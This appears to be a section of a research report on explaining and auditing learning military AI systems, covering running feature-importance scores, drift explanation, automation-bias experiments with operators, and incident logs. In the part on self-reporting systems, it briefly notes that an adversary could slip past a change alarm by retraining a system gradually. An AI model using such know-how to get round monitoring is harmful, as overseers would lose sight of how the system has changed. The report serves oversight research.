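One remedy is to keep recalculating the explanation as the model learns. Permutation importance suits this because it takes little computation. Engineers scramble one feature, by giving a vehicle another vehicle's value, and measure how much the model's error rises. Unlike a Shapley value, the result measures the feature's importance only when the model has all the other features.

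Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, adapted the method to models that change with every observation. For a vehicle with inputs x_t and correct label y_t, the rise in error from scrambling feature j is

λ_t = |h_t(x_t with j scrambled) − y_t| − |h_t(x_t) − y_t|

and the running score for that feature is

φ_t = (1 − α) · φ_{t−1} + α · λ_t

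where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest measurement.

Suppose that a recogniser uses shape and heat, with running scores of 0.60 and 0.10. The enemy then covers its tanks, and the recogniser learns from each one it meets. With α = 0.2 and invented measurements, the scores would change like this:

| Update | Rise in error, shape scrambled | Rise in error, heat scrambled | Running score, shape | Running score, heat |
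|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The first new score for shape is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. By the second update, scrambling heat did more damage than scrambling shape, but heat's running score did not pass shape's until the fifth. With α = 0.5, it would have passed at the third.

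The drawback of a fast rate (a high α) is that the score fluctuates more, because each measurement depends on chance. For example, if the method happens to replace one tank's heat value with another tank's, the error hardly rises, even if the model relies heavily on heat.

A given α smooths about as much as an average over the last 2/α − 1 observations. Fumagalli and colleagues found values from 0.001 (about 2,000 observations) to 0.01 (about 200) reasonable in their experiments. After a sudden change, the weight of the old measurements halves every 693 observations at the slow rate of 0.001 and every 69 at the fast rate of 0.01. A recogniser that meets 100 vehicles a day would therefore need a week before half of its slow score described the new model. However, the slow score has only about a third as much random error as the fast one, because random error falls roughly with the square root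 of α. An armed force could keep both, using the fast score as an early warning and the slow one to see whether the change lasts.

The experiments used records of incomes, bank marketing, bicycle hire and electricity prices, and an artificial stream of data about people's salaries, ages and education. With fixed models, the running scores were close to ordinary permutation importance. After the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the median total difference across all features was between 0.010 and 0.132. In the artificial stream, Fumagalli and colleagues changed the rule that determined the right answer after 10,000 cases, and the scores changed almost at once. The scores also showed that the model relied unnecessarily on people's commission, which the rule did not use, because commission depended on salary.

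The values used for scrambling must be recent. When Fumagalli and colleagues swapped the most important feature in the electricity data with another, importance scores that drew replacement values from the whole past became inaccurate, while scores that favoured recent values stayed close to a full recalculation. Similarly, if the method replaced a tank's heat reading in July with one from January, it would test the recogniser on a reading that tanks no longer produce.

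The most serious obstacle to using the formula for a weapon is that it needs y_t, the right answer, for every observation. In an electricity market the right answer is soon known, but in battle it may arrive weeks later or never. If a weapon used its own guesses as labels, the scores would show what those guesses depended on but not whether they were wrong.

### Dividing up the model's accuracy

A rise in error of 0.43 is hard to interpret by itself. SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, divides a model's total improvement over a constant average guess among its features. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a running score. For each observation, it adds the features in a random order and records how much each one reduces the error. It then averages these reductions over time with the same kind of rate α. If the features together reduce the error by 0.50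 and heat accounts for 0.30, heat supplies 60% of the improvement.

On the electricity data, incremental SAGE and permutation importance ranked the features similarly. One feature had no values for about the first 20,000 records. Both methods showed how the model changed when the values appeared, which a graph of the model's performance would not have shown. This is a good reason for an armed force to monitor more than accuracy. A recogniser could switch from relying on shape to relying on heat without making more mistakes until the enemy insulated its engines.

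There is no agreed correct explanation for a model that changes constantly, so Muschalik and colleagues tested accuracy on artificial streams that switched suddenly between fixed models whose SAGE values they had already calculated. They compared their running score with repeated calculations over the latest 1,000 observations. When switches were frequent, the running score had a mean squared error of 0.038. The repeated calculation had an error of 0.420 and needed 20 times as many runs of the model. When switches were rare, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078 respectively. The repeated calculation did worse mainly because it mixed old observations with the new model. These results support the running score better for abrupt changes, such as a newly released version, than for slow learning in the field.

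When features are related, the method also requires a choice about how to replace missing values. In another artificial stream, anyone with a salary above 75,000 received no commission. The score for commission was substantial when the program replaced missing values without regard to the known ones, but almost zero when it kept the replacements realistic, because salary already conveyed the same information. A military recogniser might face the same problem with engine heat and exhaust smoke. If a force changed this setting between versions, the scores could change even though the model had stayed the same.

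Muschalik and colleagues also simulated a network of water-pressure sensors, and the scores made it easy to identify a faulty sensor. This is fairly close to a military maintenance problem, but neither team used military data or tested whether people understood the scores, though both call for such tests.

### Explaining the drift itself

Engineers may want to know how the enemy's vehicles have changed before they ask what the model has learned from them. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues proposed training a separate model on the drift and then explaining that model with existing methods (*Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift*, 2023). *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) summarises the procedure as using a sample's contents to predict when it was collected.

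Suppose engineers mix pictures of vehicles from June and September and train a classifier to predict the month. If it does no better than chance on new pictures, they have found no sign of drift. If it is right 90% of the time, something has changed, and a heatmap might highlight the tyres. A counterfactual could show that the classifier would label a September picture as June if the tyres were removed. The classifier might also be relying on yellower grass, so someone has to judge which changes matter for recognising tanks.

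This method needs only dates, which a military system can record automatically, so it avoids the problem of missing labels. Without labels, however, it would miss the rockets in ordinary lorries, because the pictures would look the same in both months. It also does not show how the recogniser has responded to the drift.

Research on explaining drift is at an early stage. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, called much of it "very basic" and asked for studies with users. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* finds that most methods help people explore a change rather than decide what to do about it, and that very little work tries to identify causes. The cause matters a lot to a targeting team because mud on the tanks will wash off, but a new kind of armour requires retraining the system.

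### Comparing two versions

When people retrain a system between missions, they have both versions and can compare them. Fumagalli and colleagues mention an earlier method that calculates how the importance of each feature has changed only after a drift detector raises an alarm. They object that its explanations arrive late, but this matters less when testers have a few hours before a release.

Testers must use the same pictures for both versions, or they may mistake the effect of different pictures for an effect of retraining. For example, shape might score 0.60 for version 7 on pictures from June and 0.32 for version 8 on pictures from September. If shape also scores only 0.35 for version 7 on the September pictures, most of the fall is due to the tyres, which hide the shape from either version.

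A result in the paper on incremental permutation importance suggests a cheaper check that needs no labels. For any feature, the difference in importance between two versions cannot exceed

Δ + Δ_S

where Δ is the average difference between their outputs on the real inputs, and Δ_S is the average difference after scrambling the feature. If the two versions differ by 0.02 on real pictures and by 0.03 when heat is scrambled, then the importance of heat has changed by at most 0.05. Testers could use this to decide which features need a closer look. As with other averages, a small total can hide a large change in rare scenes, such as those at dusk.

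### Learning new tasks for the right reasons

The methods above report changes in what a model relies on, but some researchers try to prevent unwanted changes during training. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies "explanation drift", in which a model stays accurate while its attention moves from useful features, such as a bird's beak, to irrelevant ones, such as the leaves behind the bird.

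Earlier methods stored a heatmap with each old training picture and penalised the model if its later heatmaps differed. Elisha and colleagues found that if the model was already relying on the leaves when the program stored the heatmap, the penalty trains it to keep relying on them. They instead use a language model to list the visible features of each class and another program to find those features in the pictures. Training then rewards the model for relying on these regions. Because these targets do not come from the model being trained, its earlier mistakes cannot affect them.

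A network learned 200 bird species in ten stages and ended with an accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 73.3% for the best competing method in the main comparison and 83.0% for a network that learned all the species at once. On average, its accuracy on earlier stages fell by 5.3 percentage points from its best level, compared with 8.4 for the competing method. On pictures with misleading noise, it reached 64.2%, while two methods that relied on stored heatmaps reached 31.5% and 33.0%.

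The noise test is the best evidence that the network had learned better reasons. The network's heatmaps also covered the birds more accurately, but this is weaker evidence because training had rewarded something very similar. An army would find it harder to list the right features. People can easily say what distinguishes a woodpecker, but a radar image may not show a turret in a form a person would recognise, and the enemy will try to hide whatever is on the list. The experiments also divided learning into clear stages and kept 1,000 old pictures for practice, which is much closer to retraining than to learning in the field.

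*Tree of Concepts* has a similar aim but uses a model that people can read. It starts from the problem that models that adapt well are often opaque, while models that are easy to audit cope badly with change.

### A training pedigree

None of these methods is designed for the soldier who has to work with the updated system. In 2016 the Defense Science Board suggested giving learning systems a "design and training pedigree" to help their human teammates anticipate new behaviour. The board compared a system's training history to a soldier's service history and rank. A pedigree for the recogniser might list 40 training flights over desert, two over towns and none over snow.

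The comparison with a service record is only partly convincing. An officer can infer something from a soldier's two winters in the mountains because people tend to learn similar things from similar experience. A model may not learn what a person would, and 40 flights may have taught it only to recognise sand. The pedigree is more useful for showing what a system hasn't encountered, because a commander who sees that it has no experience of snow has good reason to be careful. The Board also suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together, which would let soldiers see what the system had learned.

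BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) describes prototype software that the company delivered to DARPA under a three-year contract worth about $5 million. The software audits a separate learned system by comparing that system's present surroundings with stored records of its experience. In one sample message, the system has made 1,000 runs past obstacles in dry, sunny conditions with more than 99% accuracy. In another, it has made only 100 runs in rain with 80% accuracy, and the software recommends that a person take over. The first release could detect when the system had entered surroundings it had not been trained for.

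Such messages are easy to understand, but they don't identify which version of the system was tested. If 900 of the 1,000 dry runs took place before the last update, the 99% mostly describes a model that is no longer in use. If the system learns after every run, each run tested a slightly different model. A better message would give separate figures for the current version, although there would be hardly any runs to count right after an update.

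The design may also be unsuited to learning in the field. Aviation Today's *Editor's Note* (2020) reports that the software needs to interact with the learned system only during training, and afterwards needs only the same sensor data. If the system kept learning without the software, the software would still recognise unfamiliar surroundings but might not notice that the system's skills had changed. The software also keeps only a small part of what the sensors record. The company says a year of video fits in less than two terabytes. At the stated rate, the raw video would fill about 1,700 terabytes.

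The DARPA programme aimed for systems that could identify what they had learned, under which conditions, and where they could apply it. The Department of Defense's *CAML* (2023) repeats these aims but gives no results. There is no public evidence that any armed force uses the software or has adopted a training pedigree.

### Systems that report their own changes

A pedigree records what a system has experienced, but doesn't show whether its behaviour has changed. If a system could report such changes, operators would know when to stop relying on old habits, and lawyers would know when to check that the learned behaviour was still lawful. In 2022 the National Academies identified a need for research on ways to convey rapidly how and when a system's behaviour and reasoning had changed, perhaps using people's earlier understanding as the benchmark.

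The recogniser that moved from shape to heat shows why the choice of benchmark matters. If it raised an alarm whenever a running score differed by more than 0.20 from its value at the last review, the alarm would sound at the fourth update, when shape has fallen by 0.23 and heat has risen by 0.26. If it instead compared each score with the previous one, even an alarm set at 0.10 would never sound, because no single step is larger than 0.09. An enemy could exploit this second method by retraining the system a little at a time.

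Language models offer another possibility, since they can describe their own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to explain their behaviour while other training changed it. Although the training examples for the explanations stayed the same, the explanations matched the changed behaviour better than they matched the original model's. This suggests that developers may not have to write new examples after every update. However, the models described their current behaviour without indicating that it had changed or assessing whether the change called for a review.

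Engineers could use existing methods to build a simple alarm that signals when a system has changed, but no public source describes a military system that reports its own changes. Even with a working alarm, people would face the difficult decision of whether to trust the change. Relying more on heat is a sensible response to covered tanks, but it is also what an enemy with insulated engines would want. The running scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to investigate. Meanwhile, the force must either keep using the changed system or return to the last reviewed version.

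## Whether explanations help designers and operators

An accurate explanation of a model's current version can still be useless to the person who receives it, or even harmful if it persuades an operator to accept a wrong recommendation. Researchers study whether explanations help by asking people what they want to know and by comparing how many mistakes they make on a task with and without explanations.

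### What people ask for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals, including former military personnel, government scientists and private consultants, who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The systems ranged from battle management software to drone control. The interviewers asked seven questions, such as how someone had explained the system to them and what they needed to know about it to do their job properly. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average.

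Only about half the people Hoffman and colleagues studied wanted explanations, and better ones than they usually got, though the researchers had expected everyone to. Several said they did not care how a system worked. Participants asked more often about the data, especially what the developers had trained the system on and whether it resembled the situation at hand. A good dataset sheet would cover this better than a heatmap. They also wanted to see edge cases (situations near the limits of what a system can handle) and to change the inputs themselves and watch what happened. When explanations were too superficial or too technical, they went to the developers or other users, and one person used YouTube.

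From these interviews, Hoffman and colleagues compiled a "playbook" of what people in different roles want:

| Role | What they want explained | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How much additional data would help | Realistic cases; freedom to vary the inputs |
| System integrators | Technical details | Software developers they trust |
| Evaluators | How inputs relate to outputs | The developers, when the system does something bizarre |
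| Trainers | Edge cases, and how to tell when one is near | Enough understanding to teach others |
| End-users | What data the system uses and how it processes them | The developers; freedom to explore |
| Legal professionals | Biases, assumptions and limits | Engineers and practitioners they trust |

The roles overlap, since all but two of the 18 interviewees had experience in more than one, and people in different roles often wanted the same explanation. The sample is weakest on operators, because the four people who described themselves as end-users all had a different main role by the time of the interview. People can also be wrong about what would help them, so experiments are needed as well.

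### Live displays and later explanations

The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explainability. A live display might show that a drone has left its planned route and is heading for a bridge, while an explanation would give the reason.

The National Academies' committee thinks that people in fast-moving situations will base their decisions mainly on the live display, and that explanations will mostly help them the next time, by improving their mental model of how the system works. This is the committee's opinion rather than an experimental result. The committee also mentions an opposing view, that operators in combat will be too busy to assess even live information, and so must get their understanding from training and briefings beforehand or from reviews afterwards.

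The most widely tested guide to what a live display should contain is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and others proposed in 2014. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning and the constraints it is taking into account.
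- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the predictions are.

For a robot carrying supplies, level 1 might show that the robot is taking the eastern road to the rally point. Level 2 would add that it chose this road to save time, and level 3 would add that it should arrive in 12 minutes with 40% of its battery left. Level 2 is a kind of explanation, but the operator sees it during the mission, so the National Academies' two categories overlap in practice.

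Chen and colleagues give an example of how level 2 could help. Suppose a planning program takes three constraints into account, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the display lists the constraints, the operator can tell the program to ignore that one. Without the list, the operator may not realise that there is a better plan.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

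*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on college students who directed several unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a planning agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. A student who always accepted the first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

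According to figures quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding level 3 increased correct rejection by another 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%. Trust also rose with each level, but workload and response time did not.

These results are encouraging, but the task suited explanations well. The students could spot the agent's errors by comparing its reasoning with information they already had. An operator may have no such information when a vehicle recogniser mistakes a lorry for a tank because of the sand around it. The agent was also a simulation, and the researchers could set how much it showed. They did not have to extract its reasons from a neural network, so the experiment avoided the problem of unfaithful explanations.

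Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and added information about uncertainty separately. Students again decided best when they had the most information, and their workload did not increase, but this time they took significantly longer. When Helldin and colleagues showed people how uncertain an automatic target classifier's sensors were, people classified more targets correctly, but they also decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

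Selkowitz and colleagues studied a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state best when the display included the robot's own predictions, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further. The choice of display had modest effects, accounting for roughly 6–7% of the variation in scores. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies based on the same model, also found that trust stopped rising once the display showed uncertainty.

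Adding detail to an explanation cancelled its benefit in an experiment by Wright and colleagues. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with the help of an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One group received only the recommendation, another also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received both and was told how old the information was, for example one hour. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. People who were also told the information's age did about as badly as those given no reason, yet they reported more trust in the agent than those told the reason but not the age. Chen and colleagues suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true.

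In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about both routes. The agent's reasons then did little good, and mainly harmed the performance of people whose self-descriptions suggested a tendency to be complacent. An armed force therefore cannot assume that a display that helps one operator will help another, or that it will keep helping when operators get better information from elsewhere.

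A 2022 review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, cited by a National Academies committee, found significant support for using transparency to reduce the problems people have when they must take back a task from automation. But the committee noted that studies of transparency showed people very different kinds of information, so it is unclear which kinds are most valuable. The evidence on whether transparency increases workload is mixed, although most of the studies the committee cites found no increase.

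### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Hoffman and colleagues, citing a 2021 summary of the programme by Gunning and others, report that users sometimes want explanations, and that explanations can affect how much users trust a system and give them a richer mental model of it. They also report that explanations can be particularly helpful when the AI is wrong.

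The last of these agrees with the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which level 3 mainly helped people reject bad advice. It also creates a practical difficulty, because operators don't know beforehand which recommendations are wrong. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, reading them all takes more than five and a half hours, or almost seven minutes per error. If the explanations reveal only a quarter of the errors, operators spend about 27 minutes reading for each error caught. An air defence crew could not spend that long, though a targeting team might gladly do so.

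Interviews by Hoffman and colleagues count against the programme's assumption, common in the field, that end-users and everyone else with a stake in a system need explanations. Most of the explanations the researchers had seen from such systems also covered single outputs, in forms such as heatmaps and tables of feature weights, whereas the people they interviewed more often wanted to know how a system worked in general and where it failed. Many also wanted to ask follow-up questions after getting an explanation, which a fixed heatmap cannot answer.

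### When an explanation wins too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice despite good reason to think it reliable.

The National Academies cite experiments in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. The committee draws on a theory by Lee and See to suggest that people may trust an explanation because they have followed its reasoning, because it makes them feel safe, or because it sounds like an expert. A paragraph in the vocabulary of an experienced intelligence officer can therefore gain trust regardless of its content. This is a particular danger with language models because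 they imitate such vocabulary very well.

Average accuracy can hide the damage. Imagine an operator who reviews 100 recommendations to strike, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With invented figures, explanations might have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
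| Correct decisions in total | 75 | 82 |

The operator makes more correct decisions with explanations, but also approves twice as many wrong strikes. Experimenters therefore need to report wrong strikes and missed targets separately, and armed forces need to decide how many missed targets they would accept to avoid one wrong strike.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security shows how people treat a machine's advice when it comes without an explanation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or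 wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. If greater knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more likely to accept bad advice than if they had no training.

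In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original experiment, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Across all trials in the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

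The experiment cannot show that training explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are unsure of their own answer have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures account for the practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes the groups, such as nationality and the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved training made the difference. Horowitz also told Defense One that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

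The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they had read that it was still undergoing tests. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. It would be sensible with a real system, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. A statement about testing can therefore influence operators whether or not it is justified, so armed forces have to make sure that such statements in operator instructions are true.

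Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The 516 cadet trials they counted are almost as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

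Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the Aegis system aboard the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An explanation that made operators more willing to believe a correct system could therefore save lives.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest recent experimental study with military participants. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Explainable features reduced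 the aversion.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information.

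This is good evidence that explanations can change what military personnel decide, but not that they improve those decisions. The experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, so a smaller gap means people treated the system and the officers more alike. That is an improvement if the system is as reliable as the officers, but if it is less reliable, the participants' original reluctance was justified and the extra information removed a useful safeguard. More reassuringly, the explainable features also led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

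### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army funded experiments on a simpler kind of information, the labels that vision AI puts on objects on a screen. These labels show an operator what the system has detected but not why. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked trainee officers to play a gunner who protects soldiers from 500 metres away. In each of 12 short clips, a person appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some had an incorrect one and some had none.

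In the first round, 54 trainees made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected the pictures were so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. These trainees did worse overall, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. The trainees were right slightly more often with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), most likely by chance.

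The second round was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its 27 trainees made 324 decisions, or 108 for each kind of label. With so few decisions, chance alone can produce differences of about 12 percentage points. Some trainees also said they stopped trusting the AI after seeing its first mistake, so the deliberate errors may have taught them to ignore all the labels.

The object in the person's hands mattered much more. In the clear clips of one scenario, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when that person held an unusually shaped camera. Trainees remained highly confident when they were wrong. A correct label would have been most valuable in the camera clips, but the statistical model estimated one average effect of labels across all objects, so it might have missed a benefit limited to those clips.

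An article on the experiments from the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that operators may sometimes give an AI system's output no weight. If so, a faithful explanation of that output would not help them either.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory systems are wrong far more often than any system an armed force would want to field. The planning agent failed in three of eight missions, and the aircraft adviser failed about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations may hardly look at the next one. Participants in the aircraft experiment each saw only ten aircraft, too few to form that habit, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias in real use.

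It also tested only one form of the bias, in which people follow bad advice. People can also fail to act because a system did not alert them. Explanations of outputs do not protect against this, since there is no output to explain.

No lives were at stake in these experiments. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, whereas a real watch can last for hours, and several trainees complained that the clips were too slow to feel urgent. The experiments were also too short for people to get to know a system as Wood's handlers would. His prediction that users gain little from explanations therefore remains largely untested for the people he has in mind, although the experiments with unmanned vehicles suggest that it is too pessimistic when operators have information the system lacks.

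Superiors also influence how much a soldier relies on a system. If a unit's procedures require personnel to accept any target above a certain score, their resistance to automation bias will make little difference. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Experiments on individuals cannot measure the effect of such rules, so Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams.

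The experiments also did not test systems that learn. The National Academies expect people to need better displays and better explanations when a system's behaviour changes. To test this, researchers could let operators get used to one version of a system, replace it with a retrained version, and count how many of its new errors the operators accept with and without an explanation of the change.

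### Why the evidence about designers is different

Nearly all these experiments concern operators. The case for giving explanations to designers is based on demonstrations that a method can expose a real fault. For example, heatmaps suggested that radar recognition networks were relying on the ground around a vehicle.

Several problems that operators face are less serious for designers. A designer can spend a day on one image, and can check a suspicion by changing the background and running the model again. A misleading heatmap wastes a day of the designer's time, but an operator who believes one may approve a strike. Designers also look for general faults, so they can benefit from explanations even if they study only a small sample of outputs.

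This use has some experimental support. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lage and others in which explanations helped people judge whether a change to the input would change the AI's recommendation. Designers need this skill when they look for misleading cues. However, the study used a simplified task. Designers can also be too trusting. If a heatmap neatly outlines a tank, for example, they may stop looking for other faults.

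Public evidence from controlled experiments with military developers is lacking, although such experiments would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train several vehicle recognisers with known faults, such as a reliance on sand or tyres, and give them to two groups of engineers. Both groups would have the same test images and the same amount of time, but only one would have explanation methods. The researchers would then count the real faults each group found and the false ones it reported.

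## Whether logs allow an incident to be reconstructed

After an attack, investigators have to reconstruct a single decision from logs, which are records made while the system and its operators are working, because documents written before deployment describe the system only in general. Investigators can rerun the model only if the armed force kept it and the data it received.

### What a log must contain

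Imagine that an operator approves a strike on the relief lorry because the system has labelled it a missile launcher. With invented details, a log complete enough to replay the decision might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Original frames from ten seconds before the label to ten seconds after | See the scene and rerun the model |
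| Model version | Version 8, with the fingerprint of its parameter file | Rerun the right model |
| Settings | Label appears at a score of 55 or more | Check whether a stricter setting would have prevented the label |
| Output and confidence | "Missile launcher", score 90 | Compare with the rerun |
| Operator's display | Red box around the lorry; score hidden; two other alerts open | Judge what the operator could have known |
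| Operator's action | Opened no other source; approved the strike | Judge whether the operator checked |
| Times | Label at 14:03:07.2; approval at 14:03:11.0 | Work out that the operator had 3.8 seconds |

All the times in the log must come from synchronised clocks. If the drone's clock ran four seconds ahead of the operator's console, an approval given 3.8 seconds after the drone's label would appear in the log 0.2 seconds before it.

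The operator's action is also easy to misread. An approval after 3.8 seconds might come from someone who barely looked, or from someone who had already watched the lorry for ten minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known remedies, such as requiring people to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with a system, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

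If a model is frozen, investigators can recover the parameters behind a decision from the version number and a stored copy. A system that learns in the field may have made the decision with parameters that existed for only a few seconds. Investigators then need either a copy of those parameters or the starting parameters and a record of every later update in order. They can also repeat the training if they have the starting parameters, the step size and the full list of examples and labels, but a single missing example makes every later step slightly wrong. Rounding can also cause errors, because chips that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. This changes the last digits, and the differences can grow over thousands of updates. Engineers should therefore also save all the parameters at intervals.

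### Why forces do not keep everything

A colour camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, one byte for each of three colours and 30 frames a second produces

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 187 million bytes per second

or about 672 gigabytes an hour. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would produce 672 terabytes a day from one camera each. A drone under jamming could not transmit this, so it would have to carry the storage and bring it home.

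If the model reports ten objects in each frame and each report takes 200 bytes, keeping only the outputs fills about 0.2 gigabytes an hour, roughly 3,100 times less than keeping the images. But the log would contain little more than "missile launcher, 90". Without the image, investigators could not tell whether it was too dark to use or whether version 7 would have made the same mistake, and they could not test a heatmap or a counterfactual on it.

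Compressed video might need 3.6 gigabytes an hour, but compression changes the pixels, which may change a brittle model's output. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original frames around each alert, at 3.7 gigabytes for 20 seconds, and compressed video of the rest. The compressed video is needed because a system that fails to detect an ambulance raises no alert.

Learning in the field increases the storage that logs need. A model with 50 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 200 megabytes. If the model updates every second, saving it after each update would take 720 gigabytes an hour, more than the camera footage takes. Saving a 100-kilobyte picture for each update and the full parameters every ten minutes would take about 1.6 gigabytes an hour.

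Commanders may also worry that a recorder will interfere with a weapon. GAO reported in 1992 that American commanders in the Gulf War decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriot air defence systems because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli forces did record data, and found that Patriot lost accuracy after running for hours. The Americans received this warning about two weeks before a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours.

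### Flight recorders for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the system's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out what a robot was doing before an accident and, as far as possible, why. They saw it as part of a wider accident investigation process, as in aviation, where investigators are independent of the airline. Winfield and others later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots, which work among people.

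A self-learning military system could limit the storage its log needs by overwriting the oldest data, as an airliner's recorder does after about 25 hours. An airliner's recorder is built to survive a crash, but one in a munition would have to survive the explosion of the warhead. For such weapons, the practical choice is to transmit a small part of the log before impact.

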